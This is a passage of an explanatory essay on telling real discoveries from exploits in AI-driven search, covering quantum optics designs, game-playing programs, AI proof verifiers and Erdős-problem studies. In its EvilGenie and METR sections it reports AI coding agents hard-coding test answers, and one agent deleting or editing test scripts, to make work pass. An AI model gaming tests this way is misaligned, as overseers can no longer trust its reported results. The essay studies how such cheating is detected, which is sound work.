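Experimenters have since tested the principle, for example in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019). For *On-chip quantum interference between the origins of a multi-photon state* (2021), a team in China put four photon-pair sources on a silicon chip. Two different combinations of the sources could produce the same four photons, and the team observed interference between these two possibilities. They collected data for more than 16 hours, according to Scientific American. On an optical bench, a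 part that drifted by a thousandth of the width of a hair could have spoiled the result. *Multiphoton non-local quantum interference controlled by an undetected photon* (2021) reports controlling such interference with a photon that the experimenters never detected.

These experiments support the idea behind Melvin's odd solution, and that idea matters more than the original ten-dimensional set-up. If Krenn had deleted the solution as a bug, he would have missed the idea.

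### The same physicist doubts again

Even with more experience, Krenn remained almost as suspicious. In 2021 his group began using a newer program, PyTheus. It starts with a graph that represents every possible experiment of a given size and adjusts the graph until the calculated state matches a target. His student Sören Arlt used it to look for a way to do entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted. In the standard method, which Zeilinger and colleagues proposed in 1993, photon A starts entangled with B, and C with D. A joint measurement of B and C then leaves A and D entangled.

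PyTheus returned an unrecognizable design that neither started with entangled pairs nor used the joint measurement. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (July 2025). His group analysed the design mathematically, without relying on the program, and found that it should work. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) lists it as "very surprising".

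The program and the separate analysis both relied on the same quantum theory and assumed idealized equipment, so the most convincing test was to build the design. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and reported in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (2024) that it worked. Krenn had doubted the design even though it used path identity, a technique that his group had learned from Melvin and that he had helped develop.

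A design for a gravitational-wave detector has passed fewer tests. Rana Adhikari, a physicist at Caltech, used related software to look for improvements to LIGO, whose detectors measure tiny changes in the length of four-kilometre arms. One of the resulting designs added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before reaching the detector. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that he would have called it ridiculous if a student had suggested it. After months of work, his team concluded that the ring probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

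Adhikari estimates that the idea would have made LIGO 10% to 15% more sensitive from the start. A detector with 10% more range covers about a third more space, so wrongly dismissing the design would have meant losing a substantial improvement. So far, a calculation and a plausible explanation support the design, but it hasn't been demonstrated in a working detector.

### A rule set that seemed too small

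Babak Hodjat tested EC-Star, a system that spreads an evolutionary search over many computers, on the multiplexer problem. A multiplexer has several data lines and a few address lines, and must pass on the signal from whichever data line the address selects. Lehman and colleagues report that EC-Star evolved a set of rules that scored well but seemed too small to solve the problem.

Hodjat's team suspected that the rules exploited a bug in the scoring, so they tested them on every possible input. The rules gave the right answer every time, which confused the team further until they read the code closely and saw that the solution relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules.

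Trying rules in a fixed order can reduce the number needed. With two address lines and four data lines, one could write eight rules that work in any order. Four would have the form "if the address is 3 and line 3 is on, output 1", and four would cover the cases where the selected line is off. If the system tries the rules from top to bottom and stops at the first that applies, one final rule, "output 0", can replace the last four, which reduces the total to five. The final rule needs no condition because the system reaches it only when none of the first four applies.

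An exhaustive test is about as strong as evidence gets, because it leaves no untested case in which the solution could fail. It is possible only when there are few enough inputs to test them all. The example has six lines and therefore 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs. A multiplexer with three address lines and eight data lines has 2,048, and one with five address lines and 32 data lines has about 137 billion. Each extra address line roughly squares the number of inputs.

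Whether the short rule set was a discovery or an exploit depends, as with elbow walking, on what the researchers wanted. It was a genuine multiplexer, since it did the task perfectly. Shuffling the rules would presumably break it, but the order of steps is part of any program, and programmers routinely write "otherwise" to avoid repeating a condition. There is a stronger case for calling it an exploit if the researchers wanted rules that each make sense alone, or a set that would run on a system that evaluates rules in a different order. Counting the rules would also understate the set's complexity, because some of the logic is in their order.

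### An organism that counted its steps

Laura Grabowski and colleagues also saw a higher score than they had thought possible. They evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether they were on the trail and when to turn, but not where it ended. They gained points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it. The researchers therefore expected even the best organism to step past the end and lose a little of its score.

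In one run, an organism got a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues report that an analysis showed it had evolved a step counter and stopped after a fixed number of steps, exactly at the end of the trail. The researchers' limit was wrong for much the same reason as Krenn's. They had considered what the organism could sense but overlooked that it could also count its steps.

The explanation shows that the organism's perfect score on that trail was legitimate, but also that its solution wouldn't generalize. The organism always stops after the same number of steps instead of detecting the end of the trail, so it would stop too early on a longer trail and overshoot a shorter one.

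### Strategies that looked like bad play

In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. DeepMind's David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. In DeepMind's London office, Lucas Baker, who was explaining the match to his colleagues, stopped talking for a moment. Marc Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that the group in London spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo was planning.

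Anyone who could see the program's output could have ruled out an operator's mistake in seconds by comparing it with the board. Judging whether the move was good took much longer. Silver credits the move with winning the game, but AlphaGo won four of the five games in the match and might have won this one with an ordinary move. Strong players later adopted such ideas, which is better evidence. Lanctot also points to 2023 research by Shin and colleagues, which found that human play had improved after superhuman programs appeared.

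AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, gave players another reason to take strange moves seriously. It learned only by playing against itself, and over 40 days it rediscovered the corner sequences that people had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. A program that has independently reproduced experts' results is more credible when it departs from them.

Strong poker players had dismissed huge overbets for years because, according to Noam Brown, they associated them with very bad players. In 2017 Libratus, a program Brown developed with colleagues, beat top professionals partly by making such bets, sometimes about $10,000 into a $100 pot. It was reasonable to suspect most overbets, but players had dismissed the good ones too.

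A well-chosen overbet is hard to answer because a player who calls a bet of *B* into a pot of *P* has to win at least *B* ÷ (*P* + 2*B*) of the time to break even. For a $100 bet into a $100 pot, that is a third of the time. For a $10,000 bet into the same pot, it is almost half, so even a player with a very strong hand has to worry. The professionals received a log of Libratus's hands at the end of each day and still lost. Overbets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

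Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici's light-seeking robots also looked like poor performers next to the textbook design from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*. They spun in loops that seemed wasteful, and some backed into the light. Watson and Ficici evolved the behaviour on physical robots, so a simulator bug could not explain it.

The loops helped under harder conditions. Lehman and colleagues report that the spinning robots kept working when their motors ran faster, whereas the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough. The spinning robots were also less likely to get stuck in the corners of the arena. Scoring the robots on the shortest path at low speed would have favoured the textbook design and hidden these advantages.

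### When a strange result is worth checking

A researcher who throws out a suspicious result saves the cost of investigating it but loses whatever it might have been worth. If *p* is the chance that the result is real, *v* the value of a real one and *c* the cost of a check that would settle the matter, investigating pays when

*p* × *v* > *c*

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ *v*. If a check takes one week and a real discovery would be worth two years of ordinary work, the check pays whenever the chance is above about 1%. Running a small multiplexer on all its inputs takes less than a second, so it would be worth doing even for a result that is almost certainly wrong.

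It can be hard to know in advance how long an investigation will take. Krenn dates his search to March 2014 and remembers solving the puzzle after a few days of discussion with Zeilinger. Scientific American describes him still poring over the printouts in a Vienna café in early 2016. If both are right, the full investigation took far longer than a few days. Adhikari's team needed months for the LIGO design.

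The formula also leaves out the value of finding a bug. If that value is *b*, the condition becomes

*p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *c*

A bug in Melvin could also have affected the other 20 kinds of entanglement, so Krenn had good reason to investigate even if he was sure the tenth dimension was an error. Discarding only the strange result would have left any bug in place.

No team can investigate everything, though. Suppose a search returns 1,000 suspicious results, of which 10 are real, and a full investigation of each takes one person a week. Checking them all would take about 20 years. A quick automatic test might eliminate 95% of the exploits and, by mistake, one of the 10 real results. The remaining 59 or so candidates would take a little over a year to investigate.

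A filter based on a guessed ceiling, such as Krenn's nine dimensions, can cost much more, since it removes the most surprising results first.

### Discoveries that leave no record

Nobody knows how often researchers discard genuine discoveries. Wrongly accepted exploits are usually public, so outsiders can expose them, as they did within days with Sakana's kernels, but a wrongly rejected discovery may exist only in a log file that somebody deletes. Lehman and colleagues write that most of the surprises in their field went unpublished. Researchers who thought they had merely fixed a bug would have had even less reason to write about it.

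Genuine results that researchers discard as errors usually go unpublished, so these false alarms look rarer than they are. If a field produces 20 genuine surprises and researchers discard half of them, the published record will show 10 discoveries and no false alarms, just as it would if there had been only 10 surprises and researchers had kept them all. Krenn's and Hodjat's cases are known because both researchers kept looking, so they provide little evidence about how many others gave up.

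Sometimes an overlooked idea is recognized because someone else has it too. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes them up, produced hundreds of papers in about a week. One proposed tracking how far a neural network can be compressed to study grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. Dharna and colleagues report that months later, human researchers independently published a deeper and better study of effectively the same idea. Jeff Clune, who had worked on the AI Scientist, was able to notice the match only because the system's paper still existed.

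Researchers could estimate what share of their rejected candidates were genuine by saving them, along with the evaluator and random seeds that produced them, and fully investigating a random sample. If none of 100 turned out to be genuine, the true share would probably be below 3%, since a higher share would produce that result less than 5% of the time. In a search that had rejected 10,000 candidates, that could still mean almost 300 lost discoveries.

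## How reliable the checks are and how surprises are sorted

Suppose a field produces 1,000 surprising results, of which 50 are real and the rest are exploits, errors or flukes. A check passes 95% of the real results and 20% of the others. About 48 real results and 190 false ones pass, so only about a fifth of the results that pass are real. The share is this low because false results outnumbered real ones 19 to 1 at the start, and the check removed only 80% of them.

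If the survivors go through another check with the same rates, about 45 real results and 38 false ones remain, and the real share rises to 54%. In general, after *k* independent checks,

odds that a survivor is real = (50 ÷ 950) × (0.95 ÷ 0.20)^*k*

Each check that a result passes multiplies the odds that it is real by 4.75. A third check would raise the share of real results among those that pass to 85%, but the three checks together would reject about 7 of the 50 real results.

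### Checks that share a blind spot

The formula assumes that a false result that has passed one check is no more likely than any other false result to pass the next. Suppose instead that 95 of the 950 false results exploit a flaw that neither check can detect, such as an error in collision code that two simulators share. Each check still passes 190 false results, but these are the 95 undetectable ones plus one in nine of the other 855. The 95 and about 11 of the others pass both checks, so 30% of the results that pass both are real, rather than 54%.

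Further checks with the same blind spot barely change the share of results that are real. A third check raises it to 31% and a fourth lowers it back to 30%, because each check discards a few more real results but none of the 95 exploits in the blind spot.

A less accurate check can be more useful if it fails on different cases. For example, a check might pass 40% of false results, twice as many as before, but catch the 95 as often as it catches other false results. Running it after the original check leaves 45 real results and 76 false ones, so 37% of the remaining results are real.

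*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a possible case of a shared blind spot. Liu and two colleagues had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. In twelve rounds of review, three leading AI systems found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, a checking system that Liu worked on, was running on an older model but then found an error that affected three places in the proof. OSVerify divides a proof into small pieces, has one agent propose possible errors and has another judge whether each is real.

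The twelve clean review rounds were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it about once in 4,000 attempts. The rounds may instead have shared a blind spot, or each may have had only a slim chance of finding the error. With an independent 5% chance per round, all twelve would miss it more than half the time.

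### How often exploit detectors are wrong

Measuring a check's error rates requires cases with known correct verdicts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) created such cases by giving AI coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and plenty of opportunity to cheat. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder where it could read and edit everything: the problem, a solution template, a script that ran the tests, and a file with the test cases and their correct answers. The team held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten.

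The researchers looked for exploits by running the held-out tests, checking whether the agent had changed the test files, and asking language models to judge the finished code. A person then reviewed the suspicious cases.

The judges did best. The reviewers found 12 exploits among 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5, acting as judge, missed two of them (a 16.7% miss rate) and wrongly flagged three legitimate submissions (a 1% false-alarm rate).

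Four of those five errors involved ambiguous problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes. In two of the false alarms, the program calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the arbitrary number of decimal places that the tests required. The reviewers decided that this was not cheating. Both misses came from a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge never saw the tests, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one may have looked like an honest mistake.

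GPT-5 caught every hard-coded answer to the 145 unambiguous problems, but Codex and Claude Code had produced only four. A judge that misses half of all exploits would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The reviewers also didn't read every submission, so any exploit that all the detectors missed was probably counted as honest.

Held-out tests missed some exploits and flagged some honest programs. The team flagged every program that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test, which came to 14 submissions from three agents. Seven were exploits and three were shortcuts that worked only on some inputs. Held-out tests measure correctness, so they also flagged four honest attempts, three that were too slow and one that missed an edge case.

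The check also missed some exploits. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, visible and held-out. A program that works out small cases and returns 0 for all large ones can pass if 0 happens to be the answer to every large case in the tests. The held-out cases came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps, so this is another blind spot the two sets share. Other exploits escaped because the agent had hard-coded only a few answers and failed other visible tests, so the rule didn't apply. Misses of this second kind matter when counting how often agents cheat, but not when deciding whether to believe a high score.

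Checking for edited files was the least useful method. It flagged only Google's Gemini CLI, which deleted the test script in a few runs after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up, and edited the script in another run. The programs in all of these runs were correct. The check caught none of the exploits by Codex and Claude Code, because hard-coding an answer doesn't require changing the test files.

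Contest programs are probably easy to judge because they are short. Gabor and colleagues compare their figures with those of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which tested GPT-5 on more complex tasks. METR found the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%. GPT-5 cheated in 18 of METR's 789 runs. A judge with those error rates would flag 15 of the 18, but also about 35 runs without cheating. Fewer than a third of the flagged runs would be real exploits, because so few runs involved cheating in the first place.

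### How often AI referees miss a bad proof

Liu reports similar measurements for AI systems that check mathematical proofs. Each method was allowed to reject at most 5% of the valid proofs, which matches the 95% pass rate in the opening example. The table gives the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected under that limit in three test sets: problems from the Putnam competition, the Hard2Verify benchmark, and research questions from the First Proof project.

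| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI judge | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 judgements | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A zero means that the judge could stay within the 5% limit only by passing every proof. All the methods deliberately used a weak model, to imitate cases where a proof is too hard for the checker to have found itself. Stronger models should do better. The figures are rough because the First Proof set has only 35 valid proofs, of which the 5% limit allows only one to be wrongly rejected.

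If one surprising result in 20 were real, as in the opening example, a pass from the untrained version of OSVerify would raise the chance that a result is real from 5% to between 11% and 25%, depending on the column. A vote among 16 judgements by the same model does worse than OSVerify in every column, as one would expect if the judgements tend to share mistakes.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

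In December 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's Erdős website then listed as open. Aletheia has its own verifier, which marked 212 of its answers as potentially correct. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe how mathematicians graded them. They left 12 ungraded as ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, and sorted the other 200 as follows:

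| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct and on the question, but already known | 9 | 4.5% |
| Correct, on the question and apparently new | 4 | 2% |

Two of the four new answers settled only part of a problem.

Most answers to the wrong question came from misunderstandings. Aletheia did not have the website's conventions, so it often interpreted a technical term differently, for example by using the wrong one of two operations called convolution. Some questions were faulty. Problem 75 was copied accurately from a paper in which Erdős had misstated his own question.

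The number of new answers fell from nine to four as Feng and colleagues searched the literature, consulted outside experts and published. Every reduction came from finding earlier work, not from finding an error in a proof. Accounts of the study disagree because the count changed over time. Jiang and colleagues, for example, repeat an older count of five new answers and eight known ones. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, so the number may fall again. They also say that none of the four would merit a research paper on its own.

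Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to problem 1051 and disagreed about whether it was correct. Four accepted it, and one rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, and the team eventually used the answer from another run.

The study gives a good estimate of how often the verifier was wrong when it approved an answer, but not of how often it rejected a good one. Estimating the latter would require mathematicians to grade some of the 488 answers it rejected.

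Checking a proof by computer rules out wrong answers, but the proof may still answer the wrong question. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. In one of the other three, the agent had settled two of the three parts.

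### Banach spaces and Bolzano

In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) ran a similar search in the theory of Banach spaces, a broad class of mostly infinite-dimensional spaces. Their software searched 1,433 papers for open questions, and AI agents tried to answer them. Early runs showed that the label "solved" was too coarse, so the agents gave each result a more specific label.

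By July 2026 the files awaiting human review contained 126 claimed solutions, 102 claimed counterexamples, 211 partial results and 14 results that depended on an unproved step. They also contained 256 questions that the agents had found were already answered in the literature, 140 explicitly and 116 by implication. That is more than the 228 claimed solutions and counterexamples combined.

Reviewers had examined another 41 results, verifying 31 and rejecting 10. The 76% success rate is much higher than in the Erdős study, but the two researchers chose which results were worth checking. If they picked the most convincing, the rate among the 228 unreviewed solutions and counterexamples will be lower. Verifying a result also doesn't show that it is new, and Acuaviva and Acuaviva treat all claims of novelty as provisional.

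In an even larger search, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026, *Bolzano*) ran Bolzano, an open-source system from Charles University in Prague, on about 3,800 open problems from four collections of papers. The system flagged 485 answers as promising, and the team puts the number of solved problems at 214.

That total mixes two standards of evidence. For papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, the team counted only answers that it had checked carefully and that the papers' authors had confirmed. Of the 41 flagged answers, 4 qualified, and for two of these the authors had reviewed only the main idea. For the other three collections, the team estimated, partly from language models' assessments, that 210 of 444 flagged answers were solutions. The rate is 10% by the strict standard and 47% by the loose one. The problems, models and run lengths also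 varied, which may explain some of the difference.

Nobody systematically reviewed the roughly 3,300 answers the software did not flag, and Zámečník and colleagues acknowledge that some may be correct.

### Why these rates cannot be pooled

Of 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve improved the record on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. These counts measure how well the search went, not how often it was wrong. A construction that falls short of the record can still be valid, and one that matches it is usually neither an error nor a surprise. The counts also leave out the false high scores that AlphaEvolve got from flawed verifiers during its searches.

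The denominators in these studies count different things:

| Study | What the denominator counts | What counts as a success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 200 answers that passed an AI verifier | Correct and on the question | 13 |
| Acuaviva and Acuaviva | 41 results that researchers chose to review | Verified by a person | 31 |
| Zámečník and colleagues | About 3,800 problems attempted | Solved, mostly by estimate | 214 |
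| AlphaEvolve | 67 problems attempted | Better than the previous record | 23 |

Adding the rows gives 281 successes out of about 4,100, or 7%. This rate means very little because more than nine tenths of the 4,100 come from Bolzano, so the total mostly reflects the team's estimates for that one system. Even within one study, the rate depends on the choice of denominator. The 13 good answers to Erdős problems are 21% of the correct answers, 6.5% of the graded answers and 1.9% of the problems attempted.

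Only some of these denominators are limited to surprising results. Most of Bolzano's 3,800 attempts, for example, produced nothing that looked like a solution. The relevant figure for the opening example is the share of real results among those that looked surprisingly good, not the success rate of a search. The types of failure also vary. A mathematical proof can be wrong or answer the wrong question, but it can't succeed because of a lucky random seed or fail when someone builds it.

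Two error rates for the same OpenAI release differ widely. In October 2026, after giving its model about 4,000 problems, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Within a day it withdrew three manuscripts, or 0.4%, because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu writes that OSVerify examined eleven of the most ambitious manuscripts and found a significant mistake in every one. The main conclusions of all eleven survived revision. The withdrawals measure how quickly readers found serious errors, while OSVerify's count measures how many proofs needed repair.

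### What anecdotes can and cannot show

In the anecdote collections by Lehman and colleagues and by Dharna and colleagues, researchers chose interesting stories that they could already explain, so the number of cases in each category is not a reliable measure of how common that category is.

The share of discoveries in a collection of surprises depends on which cases researchers report. Suppose a field has had 100 surprises, of which 80 were exploits and 20 were discoveries. If researchers usually fix the bug behind an exploit and move on, they might report only one exploit in 20 but half of the discoveries. The collection would then contain 4 exploits and 10 discoveries, so 71% of it would be discoveries. If the organizers asked for cautionary tales and the reporting rates were reversed, it would contain 40 exploits and 1 discovery, so only 2% would be discoveries. Either collection could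 also list an exploit as a discovery if nobody had found the flaw yet.

Anecdotes are much better evidence of what can happen. A single well-documented case, like the organisms that played dead in Ofria's test environment, is enough to prove that selection can defeat a check. Researchers could also test a new exploit detector on old cases whose explanation is known, if someone has kept the code. The results would still overstate how well the detector works, because the test would include only exploits that people managed to understand.

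### What a register of surprises would record

The mathematician Terence Tao, who worked on the AlphaEvolve study, told Quanta Magazine that AI's mathematical successes were scattered in "a big sea of unreported failures." Adamczewski and Bloom quote a similar complaint from his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They responded by fixing their list of 68 formal conjectures in advance and reporting every result, which gave success rates that announcements of solved problems can't provide. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other AI systems solved none.

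A register of surprises would need the same discipline. Researchers would have to define a surprise before the search, perhaps as any score that beats an expert's written prediction by a set margin. They would also have to open an entry as soon as one occurred, before anyone knew whether it was an exploit or a discovery. The entry would include the original goal, the winning candidate, the exact version of the evaluator, the random seeds and the number of candidates tried, which is needed to judge how much of the score was luck.

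Each entry would then list every check, its result and the hours it took. Ideally, researchers would run every check on at least a random sample of entries, even after one check had failed, because that is the only way to find out whether the checks share a blind spot. In the opening example, about 38 false results would pass both checks if the checks were independent, and about 106 would pass if the checks shared the blind spot described above. A team that stopped at the first failure would still see how many results passed both checks, but it wouldn't learn which of the results that failed the first check would have passed the second.

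The verdict needs separate fields for whether a result is correct, whether it answers the intended question, and whether it is new. For engineering results, the register could also record whether the design worked when built and whether it had unacceptable side effects. At least two people should grade each entry without seeing each other's verdicts, since even experts disagreed about problem 1051. "Unresolved" must be allowed as a verdict, and every verdict needs a date, because the number of Erdős solutions considered new fell from nine to four without anyone finding a mistake in the mathematics.

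Finally, the register should include the random sample of rejected results that researchers need to estimate false alarms, along with some ordinary-looking results that nobody flagged. These entries would be the dullest to work on, and most would probably turn out as expected.
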